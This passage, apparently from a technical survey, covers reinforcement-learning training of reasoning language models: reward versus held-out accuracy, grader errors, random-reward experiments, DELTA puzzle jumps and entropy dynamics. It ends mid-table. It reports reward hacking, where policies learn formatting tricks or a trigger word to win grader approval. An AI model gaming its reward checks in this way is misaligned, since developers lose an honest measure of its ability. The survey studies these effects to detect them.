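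The performance a run reaches also depends on the model it starts from. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this with chess, where small models take little enough compute to train many times. The models were pretrained on human games, fine-tuned on generated examples of move-by-move reasoning, and then trained with reinforcement learning on puzzles, with a reward of 1 only if every move was correct. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, models with lower pretraining loss ended up with higher pass@1 on a separate set of puzzles. The rank correlation had a magnitude of 0.93 at the lowest amount of reinforcement learning considered and 0.99 at the highest. Models pretrained on more data also improved faster, with a correlation of 0.84 between the slope $b$ and the logarithm of the number of pretraining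 tokens.

The pattern held in a smaller mathematics experiment, which used 14 checkpoints of a single one-billion-parameter model. On easy chess puzzles, the slope estimates became unreliable because strong models already had nearly perfect scores. The forecasts apply to pass@1; in the larger chess models, pass@16 stayed nearly flat during reinforcement learning and sometimes fell slightly.

This is compatible with Kaplan's figures, in which o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o at almost the same pretraining loss. Shen and colleagues used the same post-pretraining recipe for every model, while OpenAI greatly changed its recipe between GPT-4o and o3. Pretraining loss can rank models that will go through identical later training, but it can't predict how much a better or longer recipe will add.

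### What moves the reward curve without a change in ability

The logged training reward depends on which problems the software sampled and which grader the run uses. A change in either can move the reward curve while the policy's ability stays the same.

Repeating training problems is the simplest way for training reward to rise more than held-out performance. Khatri and colleagues used 48 problems per step, so going through their 52,000 training problems once took about 1,080 steps. After that, the policy had already practised every problem in each batch. Some of the later rise in reward can come from learning those particular problems, and measuring how much requires testing the policy on new ones.

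Filtering by difficulty usually lowers the training reward curve. Khatri and colleagues' recipe permanently removes a problem once the policy has solved it on at least 90% of attempts. Suppose the policy solves 400 problems 95% of the time and another 600 problems 30% of the time. Removing the 400 easy problems lowers its average reward from 56% to 30%, although the policy has not changed. In their experiments, this filter raised the ceiling on held-out accuracy, so a change that lowers the logged reward can improve the model.

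Removing groups in which every rollout got the same reward also distorts the average reward if the software computes it after filtering. With eight rollouts per problem, each remaining group has between one and seven correct answers, so the logged accuracy always stays between 12.5% and 87.5%. Sorting problems from easy to hard makes reward fall when training reaches harder problems, even while the policy is improving.

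The grader matters as much as the problems. Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic grading in *Checking the Checkers*. Programs that compare a mathematical answer with a reference mostly err by rejecting right answers. In an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct, and these were usually rejected because of language, formatting or notation. Four configurations of widely used graders accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of a set of answers mathematically identical to the reference.

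A policy can therefore earn more reward by learning what the grader accepts. Suppose it solves half of its problems but writes the answer in an accepted form only 70% of the time, so its reward is 35%. If it learns the right form and nothing else, its reward rises to 50%. Gupta and Joshi describe policies that learned to put answers in a box for this reason, and one that switched to Chinese because the grader rejected answers in English. A held-out test with the same grader would show the same improvement, so detecting that the gain is only formatting requires a different grader or a person reading some of the responses, not just new problems.

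Partial credit causes a similar problem in programming. If the reward is the share of tests a program passes, and every program goes from passing six tests out of ten to passing nine, reward rises from 0.6 to 0.9. On an evaluation that counts only programs that pass every test, the score would stay at zero. The rise in reward may still reflect real learning, but the reward and the evaluation measure different things.

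Random grading errors shrink the curve. If the grader accepts a wrong answer with probability $\rho^+$ and rejects a right one with probability $\rho^-$, a policy with true accuracy $p$ earns an average reward of

$$\rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\,p$$

If the grader rejects 20% of correct answers and accepts 20% of incorrect ones, a rise in true accuracy from 30% to 70% appears in the training log as a rise from 38% to 62%.

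### Rising reward with little to show for it

In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) separated training reward from held-out performance. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, on the 17,000 problems from *DAPO*, varying only whether they made one, two or four updates from each batch of rollouts. Updates after the first on each batch are off-policy. More updates gave higher training reward. The table shows average accuracy over 64 samples per problem, in per cent.

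| Test | Before training | 1 update | 2 updates | 4 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 28.8 | 29.6 | 31.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 3.8 | 14.7 | 17.0 | 14.9 |
| AMC 2023 | 30.0 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 75.4 |
| MATH-500 | 43.8 | 78.1 | 76.6 | 72.1 |
| Minerva | 14.4 | 34.6 | 33.3 | 31.1 |
| Average of the five | 20.4 | 44.1 | 44.8 | 45.0 |
| Average pass@64 | 68.4 | 74.4 | 73.2 | 71.3 |

Going from one update to four raised the average by 0.9 points and lowered average pass@64 by 3.1. Jin and colleagues suggest that the extra updates lead to overfitting, meaning that the policy learns the training problems themselves at the expense of others. (The extra updates also drove entropy much lower.)

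The small average gain combines large changes in opposite directions. Accuracy on AMC 2023, a set of 40 competition problems, rose by 11 points, while accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 6. The average counts each test equally, though MATH-500 and Minerva contain 772 of the 872 problems. When each problem counts equally, accuracy was 60.1% with one update, 59.0% with two and 56.1% with four, so the runs with higher training reward did worse. On two tests outside mathematics, covering programming and instruction following, average accuracy rose from 19.0% to 21.1%. The extra reward therefore came with better held-out performance on some tests and worse on others, and the reward curve doesn't show which.

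Yu and colleagues report in *DAPO* that, in their experience, the final reward on the training set often had little correlation with accuracy on the validation set, which they also attribute to overfitting. This compares the final results of different runs, so reward and accuracy could still rise together within a single run. But a developer who picks the run with the highest final reward may not get the best model.

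Weak tests can create a gap between training reward and held-out performance without any overfitting. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that used MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises whose original tests accepted some faulty programs. The weak tests added 8.37 points to training reward, while held-out accuracy differed by 0.20. The share of wrongly accepted programs didn't grow over 800 training steps. This error is fairly harmless when looking for changes, because it raises the whole reward curve by a roughly constant amount.

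Grader errors are far worse when the policy can learn to trigger them. Exploiting such errors is called reward hacking. In one controlled experiment in Gupta and Joshi's review, the grader accepted responses that contained the word "python", and pass@1 ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean grader.

### Accuracy that rises while reward stays flat

Held-out performance can also keep improving after training reward has levelled off. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, April 2025) describes training language models on a single mathematics problem. The policy soon solved that problem almost every time, but accuracy on test problems kept improving.

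GRPO can keep changing a policy that succeeds almost every time, even though a group of rollouts that all succeed produces no update. A policy that succeeds on 99% of attempts will still have at least one failure in about 8% of groups of eight. A lone failure in such a group gets an advantage of −2.65, so the update pushes the policy strongly away from that response. Any other terms in the training objective, such as an entropy bonus, also continue to act on the policy, and little of this shows in the reward curve.

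Shao, Li and colleagues (2025; not the *DeepSeekMath* team) repeated the experiment on several models in *Spurious Rewards*. Training on one problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 26.0 points, compared with 29.1 for ordinary training on a large set. The same method mostly gave no gain on Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models. Jin and colleagues found that the same Qwen model did about as well after training on 616 problems as on 17,000. So little data is unlikely to have taught the model much new mathematics. Training more likely changed how it used what it already knew, which would also explain why the result depends so much on the model.

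A noisy grader can also flatten the training reward curve. Gupta and Joshi report a study by Lv and colleagues in which the grader gave the wrong verdict on 40% of the training questions. Accuracy on MATH-500 still rose 67 points, from 4.8% to 72.0%, about four points short of the result with a clean grader. If accuracy on the training problems moved the same way, the logged reward would have risen only 13 points, from about 41% to 54%. But a Llama model collapsed when only 30% of the verdicts were wrong.

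### Training on random rewards

The most extreme separation between training reward and held-out performance comes from an experiment with random rewards. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and gave each response a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, regardless of its content. Training reward in such a run stays around 0.5, apart from noise, but accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points.

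They compared this with several other rewards:

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of 64 answers from the untrained model | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Accuracy rose by 15 to 20 points whether the probability of the random reward was 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 or even 0.001, though at different speeds. Only a probability of zero had no effect, because identical rewards produce no update. In the other four runs, training reward would have stayed flat, at a different level in each, while accuracy improved by similar amounts.

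The gains were much weaker on other models and benchmarks. Llama and OLMo models barely improved or got worse on random rewards. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a smaller model in the same family, improved more slowly and gained only 4.9 points on AMC competition problems. On the 2024 AIME, the 7B model gained 10.2 points with random rewards and 15.3 with correct ones. On the 2025 AIME, which is newer than all the models, the rewards that didn't use correct answers changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better.

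### How large the random-reward effect is

Some of the 21.4-point gain from random rewards may come from a low starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that several papers on reinforcement learning, including this one, compared their trained models with an original model that had been badly tested. Graphcore's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary on the chip company's research blog, gives the disputed starting scores as 49.4% and 64.3%. If 64.3% is the fair baseline, the gain from random rewards shrinks to 6.5 points and the gain from correct rewards to 14.2.

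Shao and colleagues' own results support part of this criticism. Making the untrained model begin every response with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%. Irrelevant placeholder text in the prompt could also improve performance significantly. Evidently the original model could already do much better than 49.4%, but its default way of answering lowered its score. For a developer, a gain like this from training is still a real change in pass@1, but a different prompt could have produced it.

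The Python result also suggests that training raised accuracy partly by making the model write code more often. Before training, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its responses, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output itself. Its accuracy was 60.9% with code and 28.0% without. Random rewards eventually raised the share of responses with code to 95.6%. Averaged over the different rewards, 58.3% of the accuracy gain came from problems on which the model switched from plain language to code. The OLMo and Llama models had no such useful habit to strengthen, because most of them wrote no code and the one OLMo version that often did was less accurate with it.

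### Why random rewards can help

More code explains how accuracy rose, but leaves open why a coin toss should favour code. Researchers have proposed three main explanations.

The first is clipping. Under random rewards, a token is as likely to get a positive advantage as a negative one, so without clipping the upward and downward pushes on its probability should cancel on average. Clipping never limits increases for a token that is already very likely, but it can limit decreases. For example, if a token starts at a probability of 0.9, clipping stops the decrease once the probability reaches 0.72. Over many updates, this imbalance strengthens whatever the policy already tends to do, which for Qwen2.5-Math-7B is writing code.

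Shao and colleagues tested whether clipping caused the gains by removing it in three ways. None of those runs reproduced the increase in code and accuracy over 650 steps. Further runs without clipping varied a lot with the random seed, and some improved while others got worse. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gains to clipping.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this and proposes model strength as the second explanation. According to Gupta and Joshi, that paper found the bias from clipping too small to carry a learning signal and observed gains in models outside the Qwen family. On this account, clipping under random rewards mainly changes entropy, and improvement depends on how often the model is right. A strong model produces fewer wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce, so the rewards do less damage and the model is more likely to improve.

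The third explanation is contamination, where the test problems were in the model's pretraining data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. In the same study, only correct rewards gave stable gains on a clean test. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random and other uninformative rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. The large gain on the 2024 AIME and the small one on the 2025 AIME fit this explanation, although ten points on such a short exam is just three problems. However, Shao and colleagues found that the model kept its accuracy when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, so it can't only have been recalling final answers. It stopped using code when they retold the problems with a different story, which suggests it had memorised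 types of problem together with a way of solving them.

### Evidence from OLMo checkpoints

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the explanations on saved checkpoints of OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model with public training data. They wrote a program to generate new arithmetic problems, so the model could not have memorised them. They trained each checkpoint for 500 steps, once with correct rewards and once with random ones.

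| Checkpoint | Starting accuracy | Mean gain, correct rewards | Mean gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early pretraining | – | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| End of pretraining | 2.5% | 79.5 | 4.3 |
| Start of mid-training | 13.5% | – | 26.8 |

Random rewards can help on new problems, so leaked test answers can't fully explain the gains. But because some of the data used in mid-training (a shorter stage after pretraining with more carefully chosen data) was task-focused, the model may have already practised very similar exercises.

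The effect also varied widely between runs and checkpoints. At the start of mid-training, random rewards produced a mean gain of 26.8 points, but most of it came from four of the eight runs, which finished between 59.0% and 77.5%. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the mean effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that 26.8-point gain, and only three checkpoints gained more than 10 points. This may be why Shao and colleagues found no useful gain from random rewards on the finished OLMo model.

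In another experiment on model strength, Mao and colleagues trained both the end-of-pretraining checkpoint and the first mid-training checkpoint on the same saved responses, with random rewards attached. With responses written by the earlier checkpoint, the later one gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one 0.6. With responses written by the later checkpoint, the later one gained 13.7 and the earlier one 2.9. Because both checkpoints learned from the same mistakes, the number of wrong answers in the batch can't explain the differences between them, so something about the model being trained must matter as well.

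However, a single run can change these averages substantially. In the first comparison, one of the later checkpoint's sixteen runs rose from 13.5% to 80.0%. That run accounted for about 4.2 of the 4.5 points, and the other fifteen barely changed on average.

The prompt also affected the results. The researchers trained one mid-training checkpoint on prompts that kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning but replaced the question with random tokens. Its accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never went above 23%. The random questions had no right answers, so the successful runs must have strengthened a general way of responding to maths problems.

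The three explanations are compatible, and each has some support. Clipping gives the updates from random rewards a direction, familiar material lets the model use helpful habits it already has, and random updates do less harm to a more accurate model. None of these explanations predicts which run will succeed, and neither does current accuracy. Mao and colleagues found two OLMo checkpoints that both started at 3.5% on the arithmetic problems. Under the same training with correct rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%.

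The dispute affects how much weight to give other results. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used Qwen. Jin and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Math-7B for the off-policy experiment, with MATH-500 among the tests. Their comparison between runs is still informative, since every run started from the same model, but the large improvement from the untrained model to any of the trained ones may partly reflect a change in the model's habits. Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers report results for several model families, use tests newer than the model, and include a run with random rewards as a baseline. Only improvement beyond that baseline can be attributed to the correct rewards.

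## Sudden jumps after long flat stretches of reward

Khatri and colleagues fitted smooth curves to accuracy averaged over a large, varied set of problems. On a narrow set of hard problems, reward can instead stay near zero for hundreds of steps and then rise sharply. The clearest example is in *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025). They built DELTA, a collection of programming problems, to test whether reinforcement learning can teach a model something it could not do before.

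### The DELTA experiment

The main experiment uses puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots. Each robot carries a strip of coloured tape, and the factory must accept or reject the robot depending on the colours. Sun and colleagues turned the game into a small programming language. One kind of instruction removes a colour from the front of the tape and routes the robot according to that colour, and another adds a colour to the end. They invented the syntax and wrote new puzzles, so the model is very unlikely to have seen a solution in pretraining.

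In the HAS family of puzzles, the program must accept tapes that contain a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. There were 742 puzzles for training and 100 for testing. The model, Alibaba's four-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of the puzzles in 128 attempts.

Sun and colleagues trained it with GRPO on 48 puzzles per step, with 16 rollouts per puzzle. They started with a full-pass reward, which is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. Training stalled because GRPO makes no update from a puzzle when all its rollouts get the same reward.

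They then tried partial credit, rewarding each program with the share of tests it passed. This reward rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test.

Training succeeded when the researchers used partial credit as a warm-up and then switched to the full-pass reward. For about 450 steps after the switch, fewer than 1% of programs passed every test. Then the rate suddenly climbed to nearly 100%, and the trained model could solve the whole family.

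Sun and colleagues call this "grokking". Researchers first used the word for small networks that fit their training examples early but only much later, and suddenly, began to get new examples right. In those networks, training accuracy is already perfect during the wait, so it can't reveal the change. In DELTA, the training reward itself is flat and then jumps, so the change appears in the log.

The policy probably wrote some fully correct programs during the flat stretch. At 768 rollouts per step, 450 steps produce 345,600 programs. If 0.01% of them passed every test, that would be about 35 full solutions, and at 1% it would be about 3,500. A lone success in a group of 16 gets an advantage of +3.87, so each one has a large effect on the policy update. Consistent with this, when Sun and colleagues saved successful rollouts and added up to three of them to the group the next time the same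 puzzle came up, the jump came earlier, although the policy then took longer to converge.

Reward also jumped this way for Nvidia's Nemotron-14B on HAS and for Qwen3-4B-Instruct on REGEX, a family of pattern-matching puzzles. The Qwen model made another such jump on BouncingSim, in which a program has to calculate where a bouncing ball will be at a given moment. The model could already solve a few of those problems, so the researchers used the full-pass reward from the start. Reward stayed near zero until around step 200 and then rose to about 70%. On new problems of the same difficulty, the trained model scored between 70% and 85%.

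The REGEX run later collapsed when training continued past convergence. An ability that appears with a jump in reward can therefore be lost by the end of the run, and a checkpoint saved soon after the jump may be better than the final one.

### What the reward showed before the jump

Someone watching the full-pass reward would have seen the jump as it happened, and easily, since the run had only one family of puzzles. But they could not have predicted it from the 450 flat steps before it. Partial credit rose early but levelled off long before the jump, when the model had produced almost no full solutions.

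PREPEND, a harder family, shows why that early movement is such a poor forecast:

| Puzzles | Reward | What the curve did | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAS | Full pass only | Stayed at zero | No |
| HAS | Partial credit only | Rose, then levelled off after about 100 steps | No |
| HAS | Partial credit, then full pass | Under 1% full passes for about 450 steps | Yes |
| PREPEND | Partial credit | Rose modestly, then levelled off | No |

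On both families partial credit rose and then stalled. The policy later mastered HAS, while on PREPEND the full-pass rate stayed at zero throughout.

Performance on related puzzles can mislead in the same way. Sun and colleagues replaced the warm-up with training on easier families. After some basic puzzles, one copy of the model trained on REGEX and another on COMPR, in which the colours are binary digits and the task depends on the size of the number they form. The two families are about equally difficult, but the REGEX copy later mastered HAS while the COMPR copy got stuck at a low pass rate. Sun and colleagues attribute this to REGEX and HAS both requiring the model to find patterns in the tape.

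The flat stretch may have contained a usable signal. A hundredfold rise in the full-pass rate, from 0.01% to 1%, would be barely visible on an ordinary plot, but a logarithmic plot would show it without extra computation. Over 20 steps, or 15,360 rollouts, the expected number of full solutions would be 1.5 at the lower rate and 154 at the higher. If every puzzle were equally hard, pass@128 would rise from about 1% to 72%. Sun and colleagues give only an upper limit of 1% for this period, so it is unclear whether the rate climbed gradually or stayed at its lowest level until the end.

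### Whether entropy or length moves first

Sun and colleagues do not report policy entropy or response length for these runs, so it is unknown whether either changed before the jumps. They also do not report entropy for the run that collapsed. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026) found that entropy rose in other runs that were prone to collapse.

In *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) made the closest measurement, which was on individual mathematics problems. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for ten steps on the same 1,024 problems, then compared failed rollouts on problems the policy solved soon afterwards with failed rollouts on problems it kept failing. The failures that preceded a success had higher entropy in their opening tokens, but the two groups looked alike later in the response.

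To express this as a ratio, the researchers take the exponential of each token's entropy, average it over the first 20% of the response, and divide by the average over the whole response. If those averages are 1.8 and 1.2, the ratio is 1.5. Two responses can have the same average entropy and very different ratios, so an ordinary log of policy entropy might not show the pattern at all.

The ratio is still far from a working alarm. Zhu and colleagues counted a problem as solved if at least one of 64 rollouts was right. A policy with a constant 1% chance of solving a problem will pass that test 47% of the time, so the problem will appear to go from unsolved to solved in about a quarter of pairs of consecutive tests, without any learning. They also restarted training from one checkpoint in two ways that differed only in the random sampling. In the version with the higher ratios, 120 training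 problems became solved and 116 became unsolved. In the other, an average of about 118 became solved and 103 became unsolved, so the version with the lower ratios had the larger net gain.

Zhu and colleagues say that these statistics are not calibrated predictors, but the ratio may still help identify near misses. When they penalised failed rollouts in proportion to the ratio, pass@256 on the 2024 AIME was 80%, against 70% for ordinary GRPO, a difference of three problems.

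Verma (2026), in the practitioner's book *What Broke & Why*, makes a bolder claim, that a dip and recovery in entropy showed a run was working before accuracy did. In that run, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on mathematics went from 1.2% to 29.7% accuracy in 20 steps. The evidence is weak because it comes from a single run and the book describes the entropy without giving its values. Accuracy was also already several times its starting level by step 10, when entropy was dipping. Training reward had by then risen from −0.96 to about −0.5, roughly two-thirds of its rise to −0.25, so it signaled the improvement just as early.

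Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give the best-known report of sudden jumps in response length in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*. They trained Qwen2.5 base models with PPO, rewarding only the correctness of the answer. They describe "step moments", when the 7B model's benchmark accuracy and response length both rose suddenly. Around step 680, training reward, average response length, and the average length of correct responses containing words such as "wait" or "recheck" all began to climb faster.

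The paper supports the claim that reward and length accelerated together, but it doesn't show that length changed first. It doesn't give the size of the rises, and elsewhere it describes reward and length as growing steadily. This change is much milder than the jump in DELTA, where the policy went from solving almost no problems to solving almost all of them.

Hu and colleagues read some outputs from before and after step 680 and found more pronounced reflection in the later ones. They interpret the step moments as a sign of emerging reasoning ability. This interpretation calls for caution because most of the Qwen2.5 models in *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) wrote longer responses without reflecting on their own work more often.

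### A theory of plateaus and jumps

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, offer a mathematical explanation for why reward can stay flat for a long time and then rise quickly. In their simplified model of training, each problem gives a starting state and a list of $L$ operations, which the policy must apply in order. The policy earns a reward of 1 if the final state is correct and 0 otherwise.

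The policy is a tiny transformer with one attention layer, the part of the network that selects which pieces of the prompt to use. It can already carry out any single operation perfectly, and that skill stays fixed. It only has to learn which operation on the list comes next. At first it spreads its attention evenly over the list. The theory also assumes that a wrong sequence of operations almost never leads to the right final state, so a reward nearly always means that the policy followed the correct steps.

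Progress then comes down to a single quantity, $\Delta$, which is roughly the chance of getting one step right. (Strictly, it is that chance minus the chance of picking some particular unrelated state.) With $d$ possible states, the average reward on problems of length $L$ is approximately

$$\frac{1}{d} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{d}\right)\Delta^L$$

The $1/d$ comes from lucky guesses. The strength of the learning signal is proportional to $\Delta^L(1-\Delta)$. If $d$ is large enough to ignore lucky guesses, the rewards for short and long problems look like this:

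| $\Delta$ | Reward, 5 steps | Reward, 45 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 33% | 0.004% |
| 0.90 | 59% | 0.9% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 10% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 64% |
| 0.999 | 99.5% | 96% |

While $\Delta$ climbs from 0.80 to 0.90, the reward on 45-step problems barely leaves zero. The policy is nevertheless getting better at exactly what those problems need, because problems of every length use the same attention mechanism. Almost all of this improvement comes from the short problems. At $\Delta$ = 0.80 their learning signal is about 7,500 times as strong as that of the long ones. They also go on teaching after their own reward looks nearly finished. Going from 77% to 95% on short problems is a modest gain, but the same change in $\Delta$ takes the long problems from 10% to 64%. (The table uses the same $\Delta$ for both lengths. In the full theory a longer list also dilutes attention, which holds the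 long problems back further.)

The length of the plateau depends mainly on the gap in difficulty. Suppose the problems in each group are $R$ times as long as those in the group before. Huang and colleagues measure the plateau from when the policy scores 99% on one group to when it scores 1% on the next. If $R$ is large, the policy has to become almost perfect on the shorter problems before the longer ones give any useful signal. By then the shorter problems produce few failures to learn from, so progress is very slow. If $R$ is small, the longer problems start to give a useful signal while the shorter ones still provide a strong one, so the plateau is shorter.

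In symbols, let $C$ be the strength of the single-step skill from pretraining, $L_{\max}$ the longest problem length and $\eta$ the learning rate. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the plateau for large gaps is proportional to

$$\frac{L_{\max}}{\eta}\, d^{\,C-1}$$

and for moderate gaps it is at most proportional to

$$\frac{L_{\max}}{\eta}\, d^{\,\left(1-\frac{C}{C+R}\right)C-1}$$

With $C$ = 4 and $R$ = 2, the exponent of $d$ falls from 3 for large gaps to 1/3 for moderate gaps. If everything else stays the same, doubling the number of states makes the plateau eight times as long for large gaps but raises the limit by only 26% for moderate gaps. In both cases, mastery follows comparatively quickly once reward on the longer problems reaches 1%.

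Huang and colleagues also trained two Qwen models to multiply whole numbers, testing them every 25 steps on 200 new problems for each number of digits. When the smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, was trained only on five-digit numbers, its accuracy stayed at zero for all 1,000 steps. With a mixture of closely spaced lengths, accuracy rose sharply for one length after another, from easy to hard. With widely spaced lengths, a long plateau preceded the rise for the next length, and accuracy on the longest numbers in the training mixture stayed at zero.

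The theory only partly fits DELTA. It varies only the length of the problems, whereas the HAS run used one family of puzzles and changed the reward. It also can't explain why REGEX prepared the model for HAS when the equally difficult COMPR did not. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that harder problems in practice may require rarer skills as well as more steps. The theory also can't predict at which training step a jump will happen, because nobody can determine $C$ or $R$ for a real set of training problems.

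The idea of hidden progress is more general, however. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, that an ability can appear suddenly even though the mechanism behind it developed gradually. A checkpoint that fails every test may therefore be close to passing them.

### How an average hides the jumps

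Reward can rise smoothly even when individual skills improve abruptly. Suppose a training set contains ten skills in equal parts. The policy learns the first between steps 0 and 50, going from 0% to 100% at a constant rate, the second between steps 50 and 100, and so on. The overall success rate then rises steadily for 500 steps, although each skill improves during only 50 of them.

| Step | Skills at 100% | Skill being learned | Skills at 0% | Average reward |
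|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 50% | 9 | 5% |
| 125 | 2 | 50% | 7 | 25% |
| 225 | 4 | 50% | 5 | 45% |
| 325 | 6 | 50% | 3 | 65% |
| 425 | 8 | 50% | 1 | 85% |

The average rises in a straight line, by 0.2 points per step. It doesn't show the jumps in individual skills, each of which stays at zero for up to 450 steps and then climbs to 100% in 50. If more of the jumps fell in the middle of the run than at the ends, the average would follow an S-shaped curve. Faster jumps would turn the line into a staircase, but with a hundred skills each stair would be only one point high, and noise between batches would mostly hide it.

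Averaging the reward separately for each skill makes the jumps visible. With 512 prompts per batch, each skill gets about 51 prompts and, at eight rollouts per prompt, 408 rollouts. The noise in one skill's average is then at most about 7 points, which is small compared with a rise of 100 points over 50 steps. This requires no new responses or grading. The software only has to record each problem's skill and compute the averages before it filters out any problems.

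Without such a split, noise could easily hide a jump like the one in DELTA when the training set is large and mixed. Sun and colleagues make a similar argument about benchmarks and recommend separately tracking the problems that the original model never solves. They add that in a large mixture the policy trains on any one hard problem less often, which makes a breakthrough on it less likely.

Choosing the groups is the hard part. Multiplication problems can be grouped by number of digits, and DELTA is already sorted into families, but the right way to divide an ordinary collection of mathematics problems is seldom obvious. Sometimes the split is unnecessary. The BouncingSim run mixed six families, and the overall average still jumped, presumably because they all needed the same code for handling collisions.

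### Jumps that come from all-or-nothing scoring

Some apparent jumps may come from the scoring. If a program counts only when it passes every test, steady improvement can look sudden. Suppose there are ten tests, and the program has the same independent chance of passing each one:

| Chance of passing each test | Chance of passing all ten |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 97% | 74% |
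| 99% | 90% |

The first column could rise at a constant rate while the second stayed near zero for most of the run and then rose sharply. On this view, the ability improves steadily throughout, and a developer who logged the share of tests passed would see the improvement before the jump.

DELTA recorded that share, and the results give the objection little support. During training on partial credit alone, the share of tests passed levelled off after about 100 steps, with almost no full solutions. A steady measure of progress towards a solution should have kept rising. One likely reason it didn't is that tests are not independent steps towards the right program. A program that rejects every robot passes all the tests in which rejection is the right answer, without looking for a pattern.

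This doesn't settle the question for the 450 steps before the jump. A full solution passes every test, so the average share of tests passed must eventually have risen from its plateau to nearly 100%. If it rose gradually during the flat stretch, the objection is largely right about the abruptness, and partial credit would have given useful warning. If it stayed level and then rose together with the full-pass rate, the jump was real on both measures. Sun and colleagues describe only the full-pass rate for this period, but logging both would be easy because the grader already runs all the tests.

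Even if the objection is right, the model still went from no solutions in 128 attempts to solving nearly every puzzle, and giving partial credit would change only how sudden that improvement looks. The scoring rule was also the training reward, so it affected both the measurement and what the policy learned. While full solutions were rare, most groups contained none and produced no update. All-or-nothing scoring could therefore have caused a real plateau in learning as well as a flat line on the plot.

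## Why policy entropy falls, and the law that ties it to accuracy

In a typical run, policy entropy drops steeply and then slowly approaches zero, while accuracy rises steeply and then levels off. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains why entropy falls and proposes a formula that gives accuracy as a function of entropy. The formula works well for runs in which nothing keeps entropy from falling. When something does, accuracy can differ from what the formula predicts, so developers can't always use the entropy in a training log in place of a held-out evaluation.

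### How an update changes entropy

At each position a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$\pi(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$. The probabilities have to add up to 1, so raising one logit makes that token more likely and every other token less likely. If an update changes the logits by small amounts $\Delta z_v$, each probability changes by roughly

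$$\Delta\pi(v) \approx \pi(v)\,\big(\Delta z_v - \overline{\Delta z}\big)$$

where $\overline{\Delta z}$ is the average logit change, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. Putting this into the formula for entropy gives

$$\Delta H \approx -\sum_v \pi(v)\,\big(\Delta z_v - \overline{\Delta z}\big)\,\ln \pi(v) = -\,\text{Cov}\big(\ln \pi(v),\, \Delta z_v\big)$$

Entropy falls when the tokens that were already likely get the larger increases, which makes the covariance positive, and rises when the unlikely tokens get them, which makes it negative.

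The reward affects entropy through $\Delta z_v$, the change in token $v$'s logit. In the simplest form of policy-gradient training, the average change is $\eta\,\pi(v)\,A(v)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\pi(v)$ is the token's probability under the policy, and $A(v)$ is the advantage of choosing it. So entropy falls when the policy's likely choices also have high advantages.

A three-token vocabulary is enough to show both directions. Suppose the probabilities are 70%, 20% and 10%, which gives an entropy of 0.802 nats. Each row below shows the effect of raising one token's logit by 0.5 and leaving the other two unchanged.

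| Token whose logit rises | New probabilities | New entropy | Actual change | Change from the covariance formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 70% token | 79.4%, 13.8%, 6.9% | 0.640 | −0.161 | −0.156 |
| The 20% token | 62.0%, 29.2%, 8.9% | 0.871 | +0.069 | +0.081 |
| The 10% token | 65.7%, 18.8%, 15.5% | 0.879 | +0.077 | +0.075 |

Rewarding the favourite makes the distribution more lopsided, and rewarding either of the others evens it out. The dividing line is a probability of $e^{-H}$, which here is 45%. A penalty works the other way round, so there are four cases, which Hao and colleagues use to explain most of the methods for controlling entropy:

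| | Likely token | Rare token |
|---|---|---|
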